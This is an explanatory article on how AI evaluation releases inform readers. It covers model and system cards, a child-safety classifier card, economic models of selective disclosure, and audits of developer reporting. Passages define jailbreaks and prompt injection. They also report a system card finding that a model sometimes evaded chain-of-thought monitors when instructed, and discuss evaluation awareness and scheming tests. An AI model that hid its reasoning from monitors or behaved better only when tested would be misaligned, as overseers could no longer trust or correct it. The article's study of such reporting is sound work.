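# How AI evaluation releases inform the public and policymakers

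## What evaluation releases are and what they contain

An evaluation release is a published report of test results for an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Developers write most of them, usually to accompany a launch, and outside testers and governments write the rest. They range from two-page forms about a program with a single task to long technical reports on a general-purpose model, with chapters on topics such as how well it can hack or whether it follows instructions. Customers use them to choose a model, journalists and researchers to describe what models can do, and officials to judge whether a model needs restrictions. Few of these readers can run the tests themselves, so most depend on what the writer chose to include.

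A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. A system is the model plus everything around it, such as filters, tools, monitoring and access rules. An evaluation is a test of either one. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let people compare models. An evaluation is first-party if the developer runs it and third-party if someone else does.

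### The main formats

| Format | Who writes it | Main readers | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | People deciding whether to use the model | A short, structured account of one model: intended uses, test results, limits |
| System card | The developer | Expert users, researchers, journalists, regulators | A longer report on a major model: capability tests, safety tests, safeguards, the case for release |
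| Risk report | The developer | Safety researchers, regulators, the developer's own leadership | An argument about how much danger the developer's models pose, resting on tests and other evidence |
| Third-party report | A company, nonprofit or university group outside the developer | The same readers, and the developer | Results of the outsider's own tests, often run with access that the developer granted |
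| Government assessment | A public body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Officials, and sometimes the public | Tests of dangerous abilities or of safeguards |
| Leaderboard | Whoever runs the benchmark | Buyers and developers | A ranking of many models by score, with little about any one of them |

The types of evaluation release overlap. Some developers call their system card a model card, and developers' documents often include results from outside testers. California law uses another name, "transparency report", for the document it requires the largest developers to publish when they release a model.

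### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written by researchers mostly at Google, introduced the model card. It was prompted by a series of failures that came to light only after companies had put their models to use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Electronic components came with datasheets giving their performance under different conditions, but machine learning models had no equivalent.

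"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections. The first two cover the model's details (who made it, when, and which version) and its intended uses, along with uses to avoid. The third, "factors", lists what might change performance, such as the people in the data, the camera or microphone, and the lighting. The remaining sections cover metrics, evaluation data, training data, numerical results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

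The proposal was distinctive in calling for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explained the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were White and the factory workers were men, so Black women had no chance of a job even though the figures for women and for Black people each looked acceptable.

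For a classifier, a model that sorts items into a positive and a negative class, the breakdown uses four error rates. Let TP and FP be the numbers of items the classifier flags correctly and mistakenly, and TN and FN the numbers it lets pass correctly and mistakenly.

- False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.
- False negative rate: FN / (FN + TP), the share of real cases that it misses. Recall is one minus this rate.
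- False discovery rate: FP / (FP + TP), the share of flags that are wrong. Precision is one minus this rate.
- False omission rate: FN / (FN + TN), the share of unflagged items that are real cases.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote an example card for a smile detector. The detector's false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, meaning that a larger share of the smiles it detected on them were not real. Its false negative rate, the share of real smiles it missed, was higher for men as a whole than for women. A second example covered a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. The first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, which is why Mitchell and colleagues call for a new card with each new version.

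"Model Cards for Model Reporting" states that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that any standard is unlikely to prevent misleading presentation soon. The paper also recommends outside audits.

### A short card in 2026: the child-safety classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card that closely follows the 2018 pattern. It covers a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with sections on data, definitions, demographic performance, intended uses and known limitations. Platforms already use hash matching, which checks uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Hash matching cannot catch new images, so platforms also use classifiers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* contrasts classifiers trained on real abuse images with proxy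 systems that combine a nudity detector and an age estimator. The proxies can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view. Platforms need error rates to choose between these tools, but according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI's card is the first for any CSAM classifier.

*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, a commentary by Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) that Mitchell co-wrote, drew attention to the card's most striking figures, which concern recall. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Its false negative rate was therefore about 38.7% for images tagged as Black and roughly 10% to 15% for the other groups, a difference of two and a half to four times. The gap carries over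 to real children only if the test images resemble real cases, and the race labels are estimates that use US categories. No one can say whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no cards.

Precision also matters to a platform because people have to review whatever the classifier flags. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate, from a test on images that users had uploaded, that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as much abuse. For every 1,000 images the old tool flagged, the new one would flag 520, including about the same number of abusive images. Precision would therefore nearly double, and the reviewing work would nearly halve. These figures don't establish either tool's actual precision, since a doubling could take it from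 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

Precision also depends on how common abusive images are where the classifier runs. On a test set of 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless images, a hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 900 abusive images and 10 harmless ones, a precision of 99%. On a platform where 100 of a million uploads are abusive, it would flag 90 abusive images and about 10,000 harmless ones, and its precision would fall below 1%. ROOST credits OpenAI's card with explaining why precision can differ so much between a test set and live traffic.

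OpenAI also passed on results from early partners, which need careful reading because each measures something different. The company fal reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit's 90% figure measures recall, and only for drawings and animations. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that reflects the company's enforcement policy as well as the classifier.

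With this information, a platform can set the score above which an image goes to a reviewer, estimate how many reviewers it needs, and keep other defenses in place where the card reports weakness, as it does for the youngest children. According to the card, OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. The card does not show how precise the classifier will be on a platform's own uploads, so the platform would need to run a trial to find out. Some of the praise for the card comes from interested parties, though the numbers they chose to publicize are unfavorable to OpenAI. ROOST built the classifier into its free moderation software for the launch, and one of its staff is among Rodriguez's co-authors.

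### From model card to system card

A few error rates on one or two datasets describe an image classifier fairly well, but not a chatbot that writes code, gives medical advice and operates a computer. The system around the model also matters more for a chatbot. In 2022 Meta proposed the system card, arguing that products usually combine several models and that a card for each model would not explain what the whole system does. OpenAI later argued to the US government that documentation should cover the system because its effects depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring. Both arguments appear in *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

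For a while, short cards continued to appear as appendices to longer reports. Google's card for PaLM 2, a 2023 language model, fills pages 91 to 93 of a technical report. By 2026, the card was itself the full report. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on the most severe risks begins on page 71.

Other parts of these releases grew, but the description of training data did not. Mitchell and colleagues wanted training data described as fully as evaluation data where possible, with an exception for proprietary data, and developers have relied on that exception. NTIA noted that Meta gave percentages by source for its first LLaMA model (67% from one web collection, 4.5% from GitHub) but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as "a new mix" of public data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) still listed three broad sources: the public internet, partners, and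 users and the company's own trainers. The GPT-6 Astra card, released six months later, mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process. NTIA complained that readers of the 2023 cards could not "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns", and this is still true of training data.

### Inside a frontier system card

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026. After a two-page safety overview and short notes on training and internal use, the card reports how often the model's responses to requests about violence, self-harm and similar topics stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built these tests around conversations that earlier models had handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not describe average use. Rates in everyday use can differ greatly. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs on a sample resembling everyday traffic would comply with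 its harassment policy, which leaves about five violations in 10,000 before any outside filter acts.

The robustness chapter, which starts on page 13, covers attacks on the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in, say, a web page, which hijacks a model that reads the page while working for someone else. Astra's success rate against indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, in which the attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it resists them all. If attempts were independent, a model that resisted 99% of them would pass a 100-attempt test only 37% of the time.

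Astra's system card covers health advice and factual errors in a few pages, and the next fifty or so (pages 20 to 70) cover how the model behaves when it acts on its own. The alignment chapter covers whether it respects restrictions and reports honestly on its work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitorability chapter covers whether a monitor could catch misbehavior by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra has more control over what it writes there, and it sometimes succeeded when instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI put this unfavorable finding in the overview, where readers were likely to see it, even though a system card is partly a sales document.

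Preparedness comes last and is named after OpenAI's safety framework, the published rules for which test results trigger which safeguards. The framework sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

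The chapters on model behavior in OpenAI's system card devote little space to outside testing. According to the table of contents, alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, take up pages 41 to 43, and UK AISI's work on monitorability takes up about one more page.

The layout of evaluation releases varies. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, the Preparedness material comes near the front. It contains the decisions with the largest consequences, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in full in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI classifies both new models as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also classifies GPT-6.2 Astra, but not Sol, as High for AI self-improvement.

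### From test to reader

A figure in a card has passed through several hands, and something can go missing each time.

The contents of an evaluation release depend first on the choice of tests. The results don't cover dangers that nobody wrote a test for. Developers also retire tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them, meaning the models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. That is a good reason to drop a test, but readers can no longer follow those scores from one system card to the next.

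Test results depend partly on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI calls its capability results for GPT-5.4 "a lower bound". Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort safety tests because the model may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI saw more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary that Mowshowitz reproduces. Testers also make mistakes. The first version of the GPT-6 Astra card gave wrong scores for HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, because of a configuration error.

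The developer then selects what to report. Cards mostly give averages and seldom item-level data, the result on each question, so a reader cannot see which questions the model failed. Developers can also leave out whole tests. In the GPT-5.4 card, monitorability fell substantially in two groups of tests. OpenAI traced the falls to two evaluations, called Anti-Scheming and Memory, read through samples, and concluded that faulty grading probably explained much of the drop. It said it would omit both from future cards until it had fixed them. OpenAI disclosed this, and its explanation may well be right, but the tests it planned to omit were the ones with the worst results, and outsiders cannot check the explanation without the transcripts.

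Comparing a model's scores to a threshold reduces them to a yes or no. From a rating of "High" alone, a reader cannot tell whether the model barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it, or how much the assessors disagreed. A developer may also assign the rating as a precaution. OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" GPT-5.4 as High in biology and chemistry, which is a decision about safeguards and not necessarily a finding about the model.

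Before publication, the developer removes sensitive details, such as a prompt that defeats a safeguard or the steps of a biological task, which could help an attacker. NTIA accepts that some information should go only to trusted groups, including governments. Without the removed details, readers cannot judge whether a test was hard or graded fairly. The test images for the child-safety classifier are an extreme case, because possessing them is a crime in most countries.

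An evaluation release can change after publication. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on September 9, 22 and 29. It corrected the HealthBench scores, removed a comparison chart that it thought was confusing, and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. A change log lists the revisions, which is good practice, but anyone who quoted the card in its first week quoted a version that has since been replaced.

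Most people will read only a summary. OpenAI posted the card's seven-point overview as a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026). The two texts are nearly identical, but the separate page omits the sentence at the end of the "better aligned" point that refers readers to the limits of the evidence, including evaluation awareness. News coverage shortens the findings further. OpenAI had explained that its findings on hidden reasoning came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. The subheading of Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the model as "capable of hiding its reasoning from internal monitors" without mentioning the instruction.

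## Economic theory on why developers publish or withhold results

A developer that has tested a model can publish the result or keep it private. Economists have studied the same choice by sellers and company managers since about 1980. They first found that, under strict conditions, sellers reveal everything they know about a product, good or bad, even if no law requires it. Much of the later research is about what happens when one of those conditions fails.

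### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, because the buyer can count the apples later, but may leave the box unlabeled or state only a minimum. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who finds no label should conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number, even if the seller is a monopolist.

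Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of his data on a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that any missing data is unfavorable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

The same reasoning applies to benchmark scores. Suppose many developers have each tested a model, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer wants readers to think its score is as high as possible. If all of them stay silent, readers expect a score of 50 from each, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, the remaining scores lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so every developer above 25 gains by publishing too. The average among silent developers then falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and after seven rounds only developers with scores below 0.8 are still silent. Economists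 call this process unraveling.

The end point also follows from algebra. If developers stay silent when they score below a threshold t, readers estimate a silent developer's score at t/2, the average of the scores from 0 to t. A developer at the threshold must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t = t/2, which is true only when t = 0.

Under Grossman's assumptions, laws that force sellers to disclose information add nothing to laws against lying. Applied to AI developers, the argument requires that publishing is free, that readers can verify what a developer publishes, that they know it has a result, and that they draw the right conclusion when it publishes nothing. Milgrom pointed out that this is demanding, because the buyer must in effect be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

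### What keeps low scores hidden

Suppose first that publishing costs the developer the equivalent of 10 points. The cost might be staff time, or the value of what rivals learn. A developer at the threshold gets t − 10 if it publishes and t/2 if it stays silent:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

When publishing costs 10, developers withhold scores below 20. Readers estimate a withheld score at 10, which is correct on average, but they cannot tell a 2 from an 18. The threshold is twice the cost of publishing, and no developer publishes when that cost is 50 or more.

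Silence can also persist when publishing is free, if readers are unsure whether a result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the business itself. One of his explanations is that a manager with bad news can pass for a manager with no news. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that a developer ran no test, and that a developer without a result cannot prove it. Readers expect an untested model to score 50. The silent group therefore mixes untested models, which average 50, with tested models below t, which average t/2. For every 100 untested models there are 100 tested ones, of which t are silent, so the average for the silent group is

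(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t).

Setting this equal to t gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t ≈ 41.4. Developers withhold scores below about 41, and about 29% of silent developers are concealing a result. If p is the chance that no test took place, the threshold is 100√p / (1 + √p), so developers withhold scores below 24 when p is 10%, and scores below 9 even when p is only 1%.

In both of these cases readers reason correctly. Now suppose that half of them take silence to mean an average score of 50, while the other half correctly estimate t/2, and that the developer cares about the average opinion. Then

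½ × 50 + ½ × t/2 = t, so t = 33.3.

Developers withhold scores below about 33, and this time some readers are wrong even on average. They assume the withheld scores average 50, when the true average is about 17.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found experimental evidence of this kind of mistake in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Some participants (senders) decided whether to disclose a private piece of information, and others (receivers) guessed what it was. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and those who withheld more were acting on their predictions.

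Combining a 10-point publishing cost with a 50% chance that no test took place raises the threshold to about 52, so more than half of the tested developers stay silent.

### When readers don't know how much evidence exists

A single score is a simple case, since a system card may draw on hundreds of tests. Milgrom considered a salesman with N pieces of data and a buyer who can absorb only k of them, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favorable. Suppose a developer has ten independent test scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and readers have time for three. The best three will average about 82, while all ten will average about 50. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many tests there were. If they know there were ten, they can infer that the other seven scores are no higher than the lowest one they saw.

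*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) uses hedge funds to study uncertainty about whether results have been left out. A new fund often trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors, who do not know when the trading began. The manager can drop bad early results and show only the later record. However long that record is, the full one may be longer, so investors can never rule out that the manager has cut something. A developer that picks the best of many runs benefits from the same uncertainty.

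### Why some bad results appear anyway

Developers publish some unfavorable findings. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of the three leading developers, reports that OpenAI published such findings on GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. This is hard to reconcile with a single fixed threshold below which developers would publish no scores.

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) model a cost of publishing that varies from case to case and is known only to the sender. A fixed cost is one special case. Another is Dye's model, in which the audience doesn't know whether the sender has anything to publish. In that case, the cost is zero for a sender with something to publish and infinite for a sender with nothing.

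To see how this produces bad news, suppose publishing is free for half of the developers and costs the other half 20 points, so the average cost is still 10. If P is the score readers estimate for a silent developer, the first group publishes scores above P and the second publishes scores above P + 20. P must equal the average score of all silent developers, which is about 14. A developer with a score of 20 therefore publishes if publishing is free and stays silent if it costs 20 points. Overall, 24% of developers stay silent, compared with 20% when publishing costs every developer 10 points.

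Bertomeu and colleagues tested the idea on 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose to issue an earnings forecast. The average forecast was better than analysts had expected, but many were worse. Their estimates imply that companies only weakly favored good news, issuing a forecast about 38% of the time when earnings came in one standard deviation above expectations and about 30% of the time when they came in one standard deviation below. The estimated cost of publishing varies across companies and is negative for about a third of them, meaning that they gain from publishing whatever the news is, as they would if they were penalized for silence.

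The model also shows that a cost of disclosure need not lead to any silence, contrary to a common belief. If disastrous results are common enough, silence looks so bad that a company with moderately bad news will pay to disclose it rather than be mistaken for one with a disaster. In one of the paper's examples, companies disclose every result when the fixed cost is smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations of the results.

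These findings are about earnings, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI developers. Still, they suggest caution in treating a published weakness as a sign that the developer publishes everything, since it may have disclosed that weakness only because it had little to lose by doing so.

### When the result is a danger

So far a high score has been good news for the developer. Suppose instead that the test measures danger, from 0 for harmless to 100 for the most dangerous, and that customers and officials all prefer safer models. By the same calculations, the developer now withholds the highest scores, which are the results the public most needs. It withholds scores above 80 if publishing has a 10-point cost, above about 59 if there is a 50% chance that no test took place, and above about 67 if half of the readers are naive.

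Many dangerous abilities are also selling points. If a model can find flaws in software, a security company may want to buy it, an official may worry about it, and a rival developer may see it as evidence of progress. When a developer publishes no hacking result, readers who want to assume the worst must first decide whether the worst is a weak model or a dangerous one. The burden on the developer is also likely to rise with the danger, because a serious finding can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release.

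*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this conflict. One example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a program to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own restricted-access program for cybersecurity tools, though Ding says public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

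In the model, a lab runs a safety test that may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. If it does, the lab chooses whether to issue a public warning. A warning proves the danger without revealing how advanced the lab's research is, but advanced labs make dangerous findings more often, so a rival can infer that the lab is more likely to be advanced. Defenders respond to a warning by patching software or tightening access. The rival either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up its research. Speeding up raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both companies. It benefits the rival more if the lab is advanced, because the lab then has a lead worth contesting, and it also harms an advanced lab more.

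In Ding's numerical example, a lab with a dangerous finding decides whether to warn others, and a rival decides whether to speed up. Of the labs with such a finding, 70% are advanced. Once a warning has confirmed the danger, speeding up costs the rival 6 and earns it 10 if the lab is advanced, but nothing otherwise. Speeding up is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the lab is advanced is at least 60%. The lab gains 4 from warning, before subtracting a reporting cost of between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 3 and any other lab loses 1.

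If the rival never reacted to warnings, both kinds of lab would warn equally often, 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would want to speed up. If it always reacted, so many advanced labs would stay silent that only 44% of warnings would come from them, and speeding up would not pay. The equilibrium lies in between. Let x be the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning. Advanced labs warn when their cost is below 4 − 3x, and other labs when it is below 4 − x. The rival is indifferent when

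0.7(4 − 3x) / [0.7(4 − 3x) + 0.3(4 − x)] = 0.6, so x ≈ 0.61.

Advanced labs then disclose 18% of their dangerous findings, compared with 28% for other labs.

### Rewards for warnings, and when warnings lower risk

An obvious remedy is to reward labs for warnings. The table shows the effect of larger rewards in Ding's example, in the same units as the gains and losses above. The accident column compares each case with one where labs cannot warn.

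| Outside reward for warning | Projects that issue a warning | Chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 60% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.6% | 60% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 60% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 61% | 100% | +0.077 |

Rewarding labs for publishing warnings produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to speed up in response to each one. A larger reward leads more advanced labs to publish warnings, which would push their share of all warnings above 60%. The rival then speeds up more often, until enough advanced labs stop publishing warnings to bring the share back down. An official who checked only the accuracy of published warnings and the kinds of lab that issued them would see almost no change while the race intensified.

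In the example, defenders' patches after a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that speeds up in response adds 4 points. Warnings therefore lower the risk on average only if the rival speeds up less than 75% of the time. When rewards exceed 4.2, the rival speeds up more often than that, so warnings raise the risk.

Ding also proved, more generally, that voluntary warnings lower the overall risk when labs get no outside reward for them. Such a lab warns only to reduce its own risk from the shared accident, so it accepts the reporting cost and the loss from competition only if it expects the patches to outweigh the danger from a faster rival. Warnings are not guaranteed to lower risk if they mainly protect the lab's own users while the race endangers other people, or if the lab profits from the publicity, as the complaint about "fear-based marketing" alleges.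 A reward reduces risk only when the lab's own stake in avoiding an accident is so small that it would otherwise warn too rarely.

In this example, accident risk falls further if labs can also report privately to a smaller group of defenders. With a reward of 3.25, some advanced labs do so, the chance that the rival reacts to a public warning falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.16 percentage points. That reduction is still small compared with the starting risk of 3.6%.

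These figures are all illustrative, and some of the results depend on modeling choices. With no reward, the model has a second equilibrium in which every lab stays silent because a lone warning would suggest great progress. Ding rules this out with a technical assumption about how the rival would interpret an unexpected warning. If the lab's lead were too large to contest, news of it would discourage the rival instead. Real warnings also often come with benchmark scores, as Anthropic's did, so rivals learn about progress directly as well as by inference.

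### Which assumptions fit AI developers

AI developers clearly want to look good. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which graded 13 companies on what they disclose, noted that publishing evaluation results helps companies market their products as more capable than their competitors'. The assumption that readers can verify results fits less well. Only one of the 13 companies, IBM, had released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. When readers cannot check a result, a developer with a bad one may be able to publish something flattering instead of reporting it honestly or staying silent.

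Dye's assumption that outsiders are unsure whether a firm has anything to disclose fits AI developers well, at least for risk tests. According to the *Index*, four of the 13 companies both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Outsiders could not tell from the silence of the other nine which had run no tests and which were withholding results. They should be less uncertain when a developer's safety framework commits it to a particular test, because they then have reason to think that a result exists.

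Unraveling also requires a common scale, so that readers know what a bad result would look like. Monitorability has no such scale yet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish results on it, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that Anthropic defines and measures the concepts differently, which makes comparison hard.

There is less evidence on how rivals respond. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. News of progress can therefore redirect a competitor's research, but nobody has shown that a safety warning has done so. A test would have to compare the rival's actions after the warning with its earlier plans, and distinguish faster research from purely defensive steps. An experiment with an abstract game cannot settle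 the separate question of how skeptical readers of system cards are.

The theories can't identify why a particular result is missing, since a gap in a system card is consistent with all of them. The incentives that affect which results developers publish also affect what they say about their motives. The reason for a gap matters because the remedies differ. If readers doubt that a test took place, a verified list of the tests each developer ran could restart the unraveling without forcing anyone to publish a score. Such a list would do little if publishing is too burdensome, and it would help naive readers only if they noticed the gaps. If labs fear their rivals, a confidential channel may work better than a reward. Ding recommends finding out what developers leave out by comparing their voluntary warnings with mandatory confidential logs of every evaluation, held by an oversight body or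 an outside evaluator.

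## Audits of which results developers publish

Several groups have audited how much developers publish. They choose a set of models or companies, list what a developer could disclose, and award points for the items they find in public documents. These audits measure what a reader could have learned. They can't show whether a developer ran a test and kept the result private, and a poor test may score well if the developer described it fully.

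### Tests of social impact

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came only from outsiders, and the other 37 include results that developers reported on their own models. The audit covers seven social topics and leaves out dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons, so its findings don't apply to the Preparedness chapters of OpenAI's system cards.

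Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic:

- 0: no evaluation.
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2: concrete results, with little about the method.
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

For environmental and financial costs, a report also earned 1 if it gave technical details, such as chip type and training time, that let a reader estimate the cost. Pairs of annotators who independently scored the same 390 items agreed exactly on 85% of them.

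Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The table shows how often developers' release reports scored zero on each topic, and how many third-party results Reuel and colleagues found.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
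| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders can't fill every gap. Only developers know who labeled their data and what those workers earned, which helps explain the zero in the last row. A developer that said it had not tested for something would also have scored 0, but Reuel and colleagues came across no such statement. So when a report doesn't mention a test, readers can't tell whether a result exists, which is the problem Dye described.

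### How much of the gap comes from the method

The way studies were selected favors third parties in this comparison. Reuel and colleagues found most outside studies by searching for the topics themselves, with terms such as "stereotype" and "carbon". A study with nothing on bias never entered the sample for bias, so third parties could hardly score zero. They scored each developer's release report on all seven topics, whatever it covered. Their search for papers also kept only peer-reviewed ones. Reviewers expect authors to describe their methods, and that description raises a score from 2 to 3.

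About half of the gap between developers' and third parties' scores comes from topics that developers don't address, which score zero. The developers' figure of 0.77 seems to include results they published after launch, since the averages for each sector imply about 0.56 for the release reports alone. Two-thirds of the scores in those reports are zeros (873 of 1,302). Leaving out the zeros raises the average to 0.56 / 0.33, or about 1.7. Developers therefore score about one point below third parties on the topics they address, compared with two points below when the zeros are included.

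In their figures for individual developers, Reuel and colleagues also gave outsiders a zero for any topic that no third party had covered. Outsiders then average 2.11 for Google's models, against 1.30 for Google's own reports, and 1.66 for Anthropic's models, against 0.51 for Anthropic's reports. For less famous developers, the advantage can shrink or disappear. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, scores 0.29, and outsiders score 0.43 for its models. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scores 0.86, and outsiders again score 0.43. The comparison still favors outsiders, because one study of one model is enough to cover a topic for a developer, while the developer's own score is an average over all its releases.

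Outsiders seem to publish more detail on the social impact of well-known models, but the headline ratio of more than three to one overstates the difference.

### The decline on bias and environmental cost

Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reports had become less detailed on two topics. Their quarterly figures, weighted by the number of releases, give these yearly averages on the scale from 0 to 3:

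| Year | Releases | Bias | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (first three quarters) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Some of the large fall in the environmental cost score probably reflects growing secrecy about computing power, since a developer that stopped naming its chips and training time would lose a point on this measure too. The fall in the bias score is smaller and less steady. The average dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rebounded to 1.09 in the third, though the third-quarter figure covers only 11 releases.

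The sample also grew quickly, so new developers that publish little could have lowered the averages. Comparing each developer with its own earlier releases avoids that problem. Meta reported in detail on bias for OPT, an early language model, and for its first two LLaMA models, but only vaguely mentioned such tests for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

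### Reasons that developers gave in interviews

To find out why the gaps exist, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society organization.

Some of their answers suggest that many tests never take place. A company employee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation. Another said that most of the seven topics had few meaningful tests and that new ones took a long time to design. A nonprofit employee cited a shortage of research staff.

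Other answers suggest that companies avoid results that could embarrass them. One employee said of bias that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Concern about reputation can also encourage testing. A university researcher said that companies worry about toxic output because it is already part of their risk management, and that they see bias or unequal performance as less of a threat to their reputation. That fits the table above, where more release reports address sensitive content than any other topic.

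These accounts match two parts of the economic models, the burden of producing a result and the penalty for a bad one. But they are weak evidence of how often each reason applies. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts and, following the interview guide, showed them charts of reporting trends before asking them to explain the trends. Some participants spoke about companies in general instead of their own employer's decisions.

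### Whether transparency fell in 2025

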